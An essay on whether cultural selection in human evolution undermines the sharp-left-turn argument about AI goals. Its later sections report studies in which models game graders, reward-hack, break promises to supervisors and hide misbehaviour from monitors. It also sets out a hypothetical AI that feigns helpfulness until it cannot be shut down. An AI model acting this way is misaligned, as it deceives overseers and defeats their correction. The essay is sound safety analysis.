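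The latest data show no sign that fertility has begun to recover. When Colleran wrote her review, some researchers thought it was recovering in the most developed countries, but annual rates can rise because women who postponed births are now having them. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid this problem by counting the children that women born in the same years had over their lifetimes. Where that number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Religion in general does not prevent low fertility either, since Geruso and Spears, in a passage quoted by Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), describe fertility as low or falling in religious and secular populations alike.

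This evidence counts against a quick recovery more than a distant one. A group that begins as a thousandth of the population can double every twenty years for a century and still be only about 3 percent of it. Average national fertility would barely change in that time, even if the group would eventually replace everyone else.

### A successful norm in a shrinking society

Low fertility is good evidence that human values have more than one selector. The Swedish families show that the norm of having few children reduces genetic fitness, and the Polish communities suggest that people adopt it from those around them. But the misgeneralization account can still apply to how people acquire the norm, because the old habit of copying successful people may itself have begun to lower genetic fitness once those people stopped having large families.

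Whether small families also help groups depends on how one measures success. Colleran raises the possibility that low fertility harms individuals' genetic fitness but benefits their societies. When births fall, a larger share of the population is of working age for some decades, and parents and governments can spend more on each child's education. This can make societies richer, and richer societies attract migrants and imitators. Competition between groups may therefore have helped spread small families around the world.

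A large workforce is a temporary advantage, because the workers grow old and fewer people replace them. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect slow economic growth. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois argue instead that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, in a commentary described by IIASA, the research institute where both work. A smaller generation with more education may produce as much as a larger one with less. That could be true at 1.8 children per woman but not at 0.9, where each generation is less than half the size of the one before.

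Singapore shows how far different standards of group success can diverge. It is rich and draws workers from many other countries, but its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore's government expects the number of citizens to start shrinking by the early 2040s without new measures. Singapore's way of life is a success if groups succeed by being imitated and attracting migrants. Hardly anyone from outside joins the Amish, but they are doing far better if success means raising the next generation of members.

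The two kinds of cultural selection can therefore favor opposing values. A value that makes each ambitious person more influential may spread through a society until it has too few young people to sustain itself, which is the danger Hanson sees in weak competition between cultures. Selection between groups could correct this only if societies with higher fertility survived in large numbers and kept their own norms, but most of the societies that might have done so are now having fewer children too.

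## What the second selector does to the sharp-left-turn inference

The norm of having one or two children could be an example of old goals failing to generalize, or of a different process replacing them with new goals. The answer affects how much we can learn about AI from human history.

### The inference, step by step

Soares presented the argument as a story about apes whose descendants invented condoms. Written out as steps, it runs as follows.

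1. A process, natural selection, selected humans for X, which is inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans became highly capable.
3. Their goals came apart from X.
4. The cause was poor generalization: goals that had served X in ancestral conditions stopped serving it in new ones.
5. Training an AI system towards a target is similar in the ways that matter.
6. So when an AI system becomes highly capable, we should expect its goals to come apart from its training target.

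In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell rejects step 3 because there are so many humans, but population size is weak evidence of what people want.

Cultural selection doesn't undermine the premise that human behaviour diverges from genetic fitness. A couple who stay childless because they admire childless colleagues still have fewer descendants than they could. A second selector even makes some divergence unavoidable, because when genetic selection favours large families and cultural selection favours small ones, any family size departs from what at least one of them favours.

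Culture challenges step 4 instead. In the simplest cases of poor generalization, a goal stays the same while conditions change, as the taste for sugar did when people invented ice cream. But suppose the couple's great-grandparents wanted six children, while the couple learned from teachers and colleagues to want none. The couple never had the old goal, so it can't have generalized poorly in them. A defender of step 4 can reply that a deeper drive for respect stayed the same, but that drive alone doesn't explain what made careers respectable.

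Step 5 then becomes harder to assess, because the relevant similarities between AI training and human evolution depend on what went wrong in the human case. If human values generalized poorly from genetic fitness, the danger for AI is a goal that fits the training examples by coincidence, but if culture acted as a second selector, the danger is another process that shapes the system's goals.

### Did natural selection have a fixed target?

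Kaj Sotala objects to an earlier part of the argument. He thinks the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that AI systems will keep the goals developers train into them, so he gave his post on genetic fitness and selection strength the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*.

He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. At first, 60 percent of the copies of a colour gene in the breeder's 100 moths are the light variant. The breeder judges all 36 moths with two light copies pale enough to breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one copy and 8 of the 16 with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the light variant leaves 45 copies for every one in the original population and the dark variant leaves 32.5. The light variant's share rises to 67.5 percent. The numbers 45 and 32.5 are the variants' fitness, and they measure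 how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths. But it would be odd to say that the breeder was breeding for fitness, since he wanted pale moths.

Sotala thinks natural selection works in the same way, with birds in the role of the breeder. It favoured dark moths in sooty English cities, then pale ones again when the air became cleaner. On his view, natural selection favoured many separate traits in humans, such as caring about one's children, rather than a single target called fitness, and people still have those traits. Developers who keep training an AI towards one unchanging target should therefore get a more reliable result than evolution did.

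The commenter leogao, who gave the example of smallpox, replied that the breeder chooses a colour and his choice determines which moths survive. In nature, colours spread or disappear depending on whether they help moths survive. That is the better account of natural selection, because a biologist who knew nothing about soot could still have predicted that whichever colour hid moths from birds would spread.

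leogao also argued that AI training can have changing targets in the same sense. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents and later drop it when its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always rewarded winning. He contrasted this with bacteria that selection first favours for making a toxin and later, once all their rivals are immune, for not making it. But the bacteria's case also has a constant criterion, because at both stages the variant that leaves more descendants spreads.

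Sotala also doubts that contraception suddenly broke the link between human desires and reproduction. People could always limit their families, sometimes by killing or neglecting newborns. Two anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things they want, and still do so in much the same way. Most people also still want children. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 percent neither had children nor wanted any.

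One commenter objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. A larger problem for Sotala is that the same way of deciding can have opposite effects on fitness. A forager who can carry only one small child between camps may raise more surviving children by limiting her family, but the Swedish families with few children did not gain descendants in later generations. If people now decide in the old way and end up with fewer descendants than they could have had, their goals have misgeneralized, even though nothing in their minds has changed.

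### A weak version and a strong one

In his replies to leogao, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people often ran together.

Sotala accepts the weak version of the inference. It holds that a behaviour can persist after it stops serving its original purpose, so developers who train an AI to pursue a goal in one setting have no particular reason to expect it to keep pursuing that goal once the setting has changed enough.

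In the strong version of the inference, human behaviour has become completely divorced from genetic fitness, which gives us strong reason to expect an AI to depart so far from its intended goal that the goal becomes unrecognizable. Sotala rejects this version, which in his terms predicts a catastrophic turn, while the weak version predicts a turn of unknown size.

leogao replied that the weak version is "the only and sufficient argument" for a very sharp left turn. Suppose an AI wants something bizarre, such as huge numbers of tiny metal squiggles, while people can still switch it off if it makes them unhappy. It will make them happy, because it can produce nothing if they switch it off. Once they can no longer do so, the same desire leads it to kill everyone and make squiggles. From outside, the AI seems to have swapped a kind goal for a monstrous one, although it had the same goal throughout.

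This example shows that a very sharp turn does not require a new drive, so the weak version is enough to establish that such a turn could happen, but not that it is likely. Showing that it is likely would take evidence that training often produces systems that pursue things like squiggles, or evidence about how far goals usually diverge.

Cultural selection undermines the second kind of evidence, which the strong version was supposed to provide. Suppose that, without culture's influence, modern people would have 30 percent fewer children than they could comfortably raise, and that norms they learned from others increase the shortfall to 60 percent. Using the whole 60 percent to estimate how badly drives generalize would double the true figure, and nobody knows how much of the actual shortfall comes from culture.

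### Retraining instead of generalization

Even if culture shaped many human values, that could mean several things for AI. One is that human values never had to generalize without further training, because people kept learning.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope presents much of this argument in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Like Cannell, he compares the human genome to the code that sets up an AI's training, and the connections between brain cells to the AI's weights. Genetic selection can alter the genome, and through it the circuits that make some experiences rewarding, but it has very little direct influence on the connections that hold a person's values and knowledge. Each person has to form those connections anew during their own lifetime.

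Feedback during life is also far more frequent than genetic selection. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope conservatively assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments, while genetic selection changes the mix of genes once.

Pope concludes that ancestral and modern people are separate training runs that used nearly the same code on different data, not the same system before and after release. If one identical twin sister were raised from birth among the Amish and had seven children, while the other were raised in Philadelphia and had one, their difference would show that the same genome can lead to different values in different surroundings. It would not show that either woman's values changed when she entered new conditions. A better test would be to follow the Amish twin if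 she moved to Philadelphia at 25, though even then she would keep learning from her new neighbours.

Cultural selection helps explain the source of the data people learn from. It affects which examples children see and what earns praise or pay, so a change in whom people admire changes what the next generation learns. If modern values formed under this newer feedback, their divergence from genetic fitness is poor evidence about an AI that stops learning when its developers release it.

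Pope applies the same reasoning to ice cream. When someone eats ice cream, inherited circuits reward the sugar and fat, and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. If eating it had never been rewarding, the person would not have learned to seek it out. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

The ice cream example is less reassuring than that makes it seem. The learning may be new in each person, but the reward circuits are old, and they now respond to foods that did not exist when genetic selection shaped them. In that sense the rewards have failed to generalize, even if the people who respond to them have not. Pope agrees that it would have been an enormous coincidence if rewards suited to ancestral life had also made people value genetic fitness once they had the concept. He compares getting that result to landing a plane at a particular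 airport by influencing only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff.

Pope thinks developers have much better control over an AI's values than genetic selection had over ours. They adjust an AI's weights directly, and an AI that learns from human writing will have some concept of human values during its training, whereas ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Developers can also step in when a system learns the wrong thing, which genetic selection cannot do within a person's life. These differences are real, but they help only if developers notice bad actions, and Pope acknowledges that it is difficult to avoid rewarding them. Developers often use a second trained network to assign rewards, and they don't know exactly what it will reward.

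### A faster process takes over

The same history is more worrying when we look at genetic selection. Genes produced brains that could learn from other people, and for a long time this helped people survive and have children. Then values that led people to have fewer children spread through this learning, faster than genetic selection could respond.

The relationship between genetic and cultural selection has the structure that writers on AI safety fear, although nobody literally lost control, since genetic selection has no plans. One process builds a second, faster one that is useful at first. The second then becomes the main influence on what happens and stops serving the first one's criterion. On this reading, cultural selection explains *how* the loss of control happened, and step 4 needs rewriting. People's goals diverged from genetic fitness because they came under a new influence,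 which genetic selection was too slow to correct.

In this version, a society could move far from genetic fitness even if its values weren't fragile, because teaching children accurately also preserves the values that reduce fitness. By analogy, AI developers would need to worry about what influences their systems after the original training, even if that training had worked perfectly.

Pope thinks the human outcome had causes that AI developers would not reproduce. He argues that they would get a sharp left turn for the same reasons only if they built a learner whose training objective left out human aims, gave it billions of times more optimization than the process that produced it, and never supervised it. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other carmakers can't learn from this whether their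 own cars will, because they don't use landmines.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), answers that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. We often know why something happened and that the same mechanism won't recur exactly, yet still treat the case as a guide.

Pope is right that a known mechanism is more useful than a resemblance between outcomes. A carmaker that hears another company's cars exploded because of landmines on their wheels needs to check its own wheels. If it finds no landmines, the other company's accidents are a poor reason to expect more explosions. Genetic selection had no foresight and could not respond quickly to the effects of culture. AI developers can foresee such effects and respond quickly if they monitor what shapes their systems. We have to learn whether they do from how companies build AI,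 not from human evolution.

Cultural selection has also not fully displaced genetic selection in humans. Tibetan families seem to send sons to monasteries in ways that limit the loss of genetic fitness, and people everywhere still love their children. Inherited preferences still influence what people accept from others, so a selection process may continue to set limits after it is no longer dominant.

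### Values follow the signal

On the most optimistic reading of the human case, values follow whatever process is currently shaping them. People wanted large families or long careers depending on which their surroundings rewarded. If AI systems are similar, developers should study what their training rewards and spend less time on evolution.

Another commenter on Sotala's post makes this argument about *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. One standard method, called REINFORCE, changes the system's weights, θ, according to the rule

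Δθ = *α* *G* ∇ log *π*(*a*|*s*).

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log *π* is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that action more likely. *G* is the total reward that followed, and *α* scales all the adjustments. If *G* doubles, training reinforces the action twice as strongly, but the direction of the adjustment stays the same because it depends on what the system did. The commenter therefore expects the actions that training reinforced to be a better guide to a system's behaviour than an abstract goal that we attribute to the training.

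The same commenter mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the upper right. Researchers present this as a failure of generalization, but the commenter sees the behavior as consistent with the mouse's training, which had reinforced going to the upper right.

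Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer who wanted the mouse to seek cheese would still be disappointed. They could have spotted the risk by studying the training, because the cheese was always in the corner, so no reward could have taught the mouse to tell the two apart. Prestige and large families may have gone together in a similar way until modern careers separated them, and many people then pursued prestige. So examining the signal means checking that developers reward the right thing and looking for anything else that always accompanies it.

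A character called Simplicia takes the optimistic view further in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and AI. Her opponent expects the first artificial general intelligence to have goals that bear no resemblance to the criterion that produced it. Simplicia calls this an ideological conviction that experience contradicts, because developers constantly train systems for specific tasks. Her reply is strong against the claim that training cannot shape goals at all, but weaker against the sharp-left-turn inference, which concerns conditions unlike those in training, as when the simulated mouse stopped doing its task well after someone moved the cheese.

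Values that follow the current signal can also be lost when it changes. Suppose a company trains an assistant to give honest advice, then lets it keep learning from how much its customers buy. If its values follow the current signal closely, it will not stay honest. Good training protects a system only while later feedback supports what it learned, or if its values resist that feedback. The Amish protect their values in a similar way, by limiting what their children learn from outsiders.

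### How much should the human case change our minds?

A probability calculation can show where these disagreements matter. Let M be the hypothesis that when a selected system's capability jumps, its goals usually diverge from what it was selected for, because they generalize poorly. The rival hypothesis is that its goals usually still match what it was selected for. The evidence is that human goals diverged from genetic fitness. The numbers that follow are invented.

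Suppose someone starts with even odds, 50 percent for each hypothesis, and thinks the human outcome had a probability of 0.9 if M is true. If the rival is true, the outcome would be a surprise, so they give it 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of M becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75 percent.

Now they learn about cultural selection. Even if goals usually stay attached to their selector, human goals might well have moved away from genetic fitness because culture was also selecting them. The outcome is no longer surprising under the rival hypothesis, and they raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.8. M then gets

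0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53 percent.

The human case has gone from fairly strong evidence to almost none, although nobody has disputed that human goals diverged.

This result depends mostly on the 0.8 estimate for the rival. Lowering it to 0.5 would raise the final figure from 53 percent to 64, while raising the 0.9 to certainty would raise it only to about 56. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how far the evidence shifts the odds, and it falls from 3 to about 1.1 whatever the starting odds. Someone who began with 20 percent for M would end with about 43 percent under the first estimates and 22 percent under the second.

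The 0.8 therefore needs a defence. It assumes that cultural selection was likely to move values far from fitness, even if the underlying goals generalized well. The evidence from Polish communities gives this assumption some support in the case of small families. But if someone thinks there is only an even chance that culture was strong enough, the rival's probability is the average of 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55, and M ends at 62 percent.

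The estimate also differs between values. Culture explains little about why people enjoy zero-calorie sweeteners, so cultural selection gives no reason to raise the 0.3 there. Pope's account might raise it for another reason, because a learner whose circuits reward sweetness will come to like sweet things whether or not goals usually detach. A defender of M also can't recover the lost confidence by counting sweeteners, contraception and sperm banks as three separate updates, because all three examples come from one species with one evolutionary history and are far from independent. If they were independent, a ratio of 3 for each would take even odds to 96 percent.

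The calculation also depends on what M includes. Here M concerns poor generalization, so culture is a rival explanation. Someone who worries about faster processes taking over could define M more broadly, as the claim that highly capable products usually escape their selector's influence by some route. Culture would then be how humans escaped, and there would be less reason to raise the rival's probability to 0.8. Cultural selection therefore counts against the claim that goals generalize poorly, but not against the claim that selectors lose control of highly capable products.

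Genetic selection acted on human ancestors for millions of years and produced capable people who understand its criterion and mostly don't pursue it. This one example is enough to refute the claim that strong selection for X *must* produce a mind that wants X. This part of the inference holds whichever definition someone prefers, and whether old drives, culture or both caused the divergence. But a single example doesn't show how often such divergence happens. The simulated mouse demonstrates the same possibility in a trained network, on a much smaller scale and without any dispute about what selected its behaviour.

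## Whether AI development contains a second selector

Cultural selection can explain why human goals diverged from genetic fitness, but an AI system has no village, teachers or prestigious neighbours. If nothing in AI development does what culture did, the human case provides little evidence about how developers might lose control to a faster process.

### Was culture a one-time release?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the sudden growth in human abilities had a cause that AI developers have already removed. What an animal learns disappears when it dies, so its young start again from their genes. Human culture let each generation pass on part of its learning. If, as Pope supposes, only one part in 10,000 survives, culture would still preserve the equivalent of about 120,000 of the 1.2 billion adjustments he counts in one person's brain, in the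 time genes go through one round of selection. By this estimate, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

On this account, culture made use of a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste, and it could do so only once. Pope sees no similar waste in AI development, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. They train each leading model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering their learning would not produce a sudden jump.

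Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they seek out data that teach them new skills. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and to leave developers time for experiments.

Mowshowitz replies that these two processes are close counterparts of culture, since people also worked out how to train other people and created material to teach their children. If an AI system could do research as well as a person, but faster and in many copies, he sees no reason why progress shouldn't speed up enormously. He also rejects Pope's condition that the faster process must have billions of times more optimization behind it, since it only has to be better at what matters. The faster process also doesn't have to escape supervision completely, because a supervisor can be present throughout and still be too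 weak. Genetic fitness has always limited culture; monastic orders, for example, could never recruit everyone. But it limited culture more effectively when culture changed slowly.

Mowshowitz also asks us to imagine that civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that we would surely be less worried about AI in that case, so what really happened must count as evidence for worry. Pope replied in a comment that once culture began, the human outcome was almost certain whether or not capable systems generally tend to take sharp left turns, so it doesn't change the odds that they do. That follows only if one is very confident in Pope's account of what culture did.

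That account is open to doubt because other animals also pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave them dams. Monkeys have brain cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they watch another monkey perform it, which may help them imitate. If passing on more learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that they had not already done much more of it. Perhaps our ancestors already passed on as much as was useful, and then something else changed. Culture may have become a separate search process, in which many brains working at once discovered fire, language and trade.

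If a people had always been able to memorize a short spell but had never found one that worked, measuring their memories would not have revealed that a sudden change was coming. Children today are remarkably good at learning from others, but this ability may be more a result of culture than its cause, because human genes have had thousands of generations to adapt to life with culture.

Pope has a good answer to the beaver example, since a dam does not improve with each generation as a technique can. He may well be right that accumulation made the difference. But if we don't know what started culture, we can't rule out something similar starting among AI systems.

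### Four candidates

A counterpart to culture in AI development would have to make some variants more common than others by a criterion that differs from the developers' aims. It would be most dangerous if it also worked faster than developers could respond.

| Candidate | What varies? | What gets copied? | What does it favour? | Do developers control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | A system's attempts at a task | Tendencies behind high-scoring attempts, through changes to the weights | Whatever the grader scores highly | They choose the grader, but may not know everything it rewards |
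| Developers' choice of models | Model versions and training methods | Weights, designs and data used in the next version | Good test results, low cost and sales | Yes, but only as well as their tests measure what they want |
| Users and markets | Rival products | Popular systems, which earn money for more copies and for successors | Whatever customers pay for and keep using | Each company controls its product but not demand |
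| Outputs that reach other models | Texts, methods and personas | Their content, through training data or messages | Whatever people post, filters keep and models readily reproduce | Partly, by filtering data and limiting messages |

### Do models pursue what the grader rewards?

In reinforcement learning, the *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that aims for high scores and one that aims to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents, which implied opposite grader preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader must have influenced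 what they did. Stating the preference in a prompt would have been a worse test, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize the experiment.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. In a late version, the first copy broke its promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent, so both usually followed the grader over the company's leaders. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage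 points during training.

A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations that measured harmless habits, such as using double quotation marks. As training continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. The model's preferences changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with versions of it that had been rewarded in training for cheating on tests. Opposite beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the retrained versions' behaviour by 86. Learning to exploit particular loopholes may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

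These results are strong evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but not that released models seek reward, since companies normally add safety training. Even the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

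### Does earlier training protect a model?

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether values taught first could survive later rewards for breaking them. They trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution of five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. The training used invented documents, example answers and then reinforcement learning, in which another AI model judged whether answers followed the constitution. They then trained both the original model and the constitution-trained versions on coding tasks with loopholes.

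The tasks used to measure cheating had tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

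But some of the earlier training survived. Khursheed and colleagues also used short writing tasks whose instructions revealed a flaw in the grading, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". The constitution-trained models still cheated less on these than the original model did. The new rewards thus had the most effect on tasks that resembled the new training, which only partly supports the view that values follow the current signal.

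Rewarding a model for cheating on tasks can also change its behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Presenting the cheating as permitted during training partly prevented this.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen reasons that living things have drives because they must work to stay alive, whereas a language model produces outputs for others. The o3 results count against the claim about prompts. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the model also saw data showing that a grader rewarded even ones, and it disregarded the user. Heylighen could still be right that models have no drive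 to survive, since training can reinforce whatever scores well without one.

The coding rewards resemble culture in that they came after an earlier source of values and favoured something else, as a career can for someone with a traditional upbringing. But developers chose both the earlier source and the coding rewards, and could remove the loopholes if they found them. A flawed grader is more like the inherited reward for sweetness, which sucralose also triggers, than like culture.

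### When developers choose among models

Developers also compare models and build on the ones that do best. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens if they choose models by alignment tests. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning anything that influences its behaviour. Every belief has one score for how good it looks on the test and another for its real value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores contribute more to the next generation, and real value has no separate influence.

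In the simplest version, both scores follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of *ρ*. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

¼ − arcsin(*ρ*)/2π.

The share of deceptive beliefs is 25 percent if the test is uncorrelated with real value, about 10 percent if the correlation is 0.8, and zero if it is perfect. Selection can increase this share. With no correlation, it rose to about 35 percent on average, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and kept those that looked good, whether or not they did harm.

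In another version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs at the start, about 32 percent of the final models' beliefs were deceptive. The increase was probably smaller than these two figures suggest, because the other clusters can also produce some beliefs that look good and do harm.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Making the test a better guide to real value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, on its own, lowered the models' real value. Combining both with random changes between generations reduced deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and increased real value, while test scores hardly changed. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the simulation doesn't show whether all three are necessary.

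In the simulation, beliefs are separate items with fixed effects, all evaluators judge alike, and harm never directly affects selection, whereas a real company might withdraw a model that harmed its customers. The simulation shows that tests can select for whatever helps a model pass them, but not how strongly real tests do so. Developers are like the breeder who liked pale moths, in that they may misjudge what they are breeding but still decide which lines continue.

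### When users and markets choose

No single developer decides what customers will buy. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether competition for human support would favour AI systems that benefit people. They model *lineages*, families of AI systems that inherit the same behaviour. Each copy either uses some of its resources to help people or puts them all into multiplying. Occasionally a shared failure, such as an energy shortage, hits every copy at once, and most copies depend on people for repair.

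It isn't enough that people in general benefit. If helpful systems make humanity richer and better able to support AI, selfish lineages share that advantage without paying for it, much as Turkana families gain from raids even if their own sons stay at home. Helping can spread only if people favour the systems that help. When people do so only by repairing them after failures, selection favours a lineage that helps in a share *f* of cases, where

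*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/*r*.

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and release, and *c* is the share of resources that helping uses. People repair helpful copies with probability *s* and selfish ones with probability 1 − *s*, and *r* is the difference, 2*s* − 1. The last term compares a lineage's ability to repair itself, *h*_A, with people's ability to repair it, *h*_H. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours giving no help.

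If *p* is 0.02, *c* is 0.1, systems can't repair themselves and people always recognize which systems helped, selection favours helping in 20 percent of cases. This falls to about 8 percent when *s* is 0.9, and to zero when *s* is below about 0.855. Even with perfect recognition, it falls to zero once systems can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can repair them.

Rewards in normal times can do much more. If *B* is the reward as a share of a copy's normal growth, selection favours always helping when *rB* ≥ *c*. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's choices in place of relatedness. If *s* is 0.9, a reward of 12.5 percent offsets a cost of 10 percent.

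Punishing selfish systems works only up to a point. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, merely appearing to help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent. People misjudge one system in ten, but they always mistake systems that merely appear to help for helpful ones. The table shows growth relative to a selfish system that is never punished.

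| Growth lost as a penalty | Selfish | Truly helpful | Apparently helpful | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30 percent | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90 percent | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty leaves selfishness advantageous, while a severe one harms misjudged helpful systems so much that faking helpfulness works better. Lo and Zhao cite a similar result from Baker and colleagues (2025), in which reasoning models under strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning hid it instead of stopping. In a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, many AI agents also tried to understand or fool the system that scored them.

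Control may have only temporary effects. Suppose that helping reduces growth by 5 percent per cycle, and that people lift the penalties and stop distinguishing helpful systems from selfish ones. After 50 cycles, roughly one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8 percent of its earlier value. People also have a reason to leave the checking to others, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it.

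Lo and Zhao assume in their model that helping people slows a system's growth. But a commercial assistant often grows faster by helping, because customers pay for help. Rewards might then easily make up for any slowdown, provided customers can tell good advice from flattery. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, partly because nobody can yet estimate the numbers well. They also use "alignment" to refer only to behaviour, so a system with alien goals would count as aligned as long as it helped people.

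Markets resemble competition between human groups more than they resemble one person learning from another. A successful company earns the money to run more copies of its model, and rivals imitate it. No single company has much control over this competition, but it works through contracts, budgets and new model versions, which people can still change.

### When models learn from one another

Until now, a cultural value has needed people to hold it and pass it on. This has limited the harm it can do, because a value that ruins a community also tends to lose the people who teach it. The Shakers' rule of celibacy, for example, almost disappeared as their numbers fell. This safeguard is weak even today, as very low fertility shows. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on much of culture, that safeguard could disappear, and a harmful idea could keep spreading even as fewer people held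 it or benefited from it.

In an early case from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them, so the text became available for training later models. A few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Their developers had not chosen the persona, but it spread because people found it fascinating, so this was still partly human cultural selection.

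Heylighen is more hopeful about the same route because language models learn human values along with human knowledge from what people write. This gives people a large influence on what models learn first. That influence could weaken if later models learned mostly from text written by earlier models, especially if nobody checked which ideas models reproduced most readily.

Agents can also influence one another without new training, which complicates Pope's claim that AI development has no reserve of wasted learning. A chatbot may use a new method well after someone explains it, but a new conversation normally starts without that method. As agents take on longer tasks, they may discover more that is lost when the work ends. If they could save useful methods for other agents, that learning would start to accumulate, as human learning did through culture.

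It could also accumulate much faster than developers release new models. Lo and Zhao put a cycle of training and release at three months to a year. If agents exchanged notes every hour, they would have more than 2,000 exchanges in three months. Notes that made agents successful might spread, but so might notes that were merely persuasive or that contained instructions to copy them, much as a religion can spread by making preaching a duty.

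This candidate most closely resembles culture. Ideas pass directly from one learner to another, and the ideas that spread need not match what the original training aimed for. Learners can interact many times before the slower process responds. The other candidates change systems mainly through training or companies' decisions about which systems to run and develop.

AI development differs from human evolution in several ways. Developers can read agents' messages, filter training data, erase saved notes and retrain a model, whereas genetic selection had no such direct control over human culture. Agents that are copies of one model also start with identical weights, so they may vary less than the people in a village, leaving selection less to act on, although a persuasive mistake could spread through all of them. A note affects an agent only while the agent can read it, unless later training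 builds the habit into the weights.

The best evidence for change in models' aims concerns the reward signal, which developers choose. There is no comparable evidence yet that values spread between models because they are good at spreading. Researchers could test this by giving groups of agents a shared memory, rewarding them only for their work and recording which habits became common. If habits that did not increase the reward spread, and remained after researchers had erased that memory and trained new models on the agents' outputs, AI systems would have something much closer to a culture of their own.
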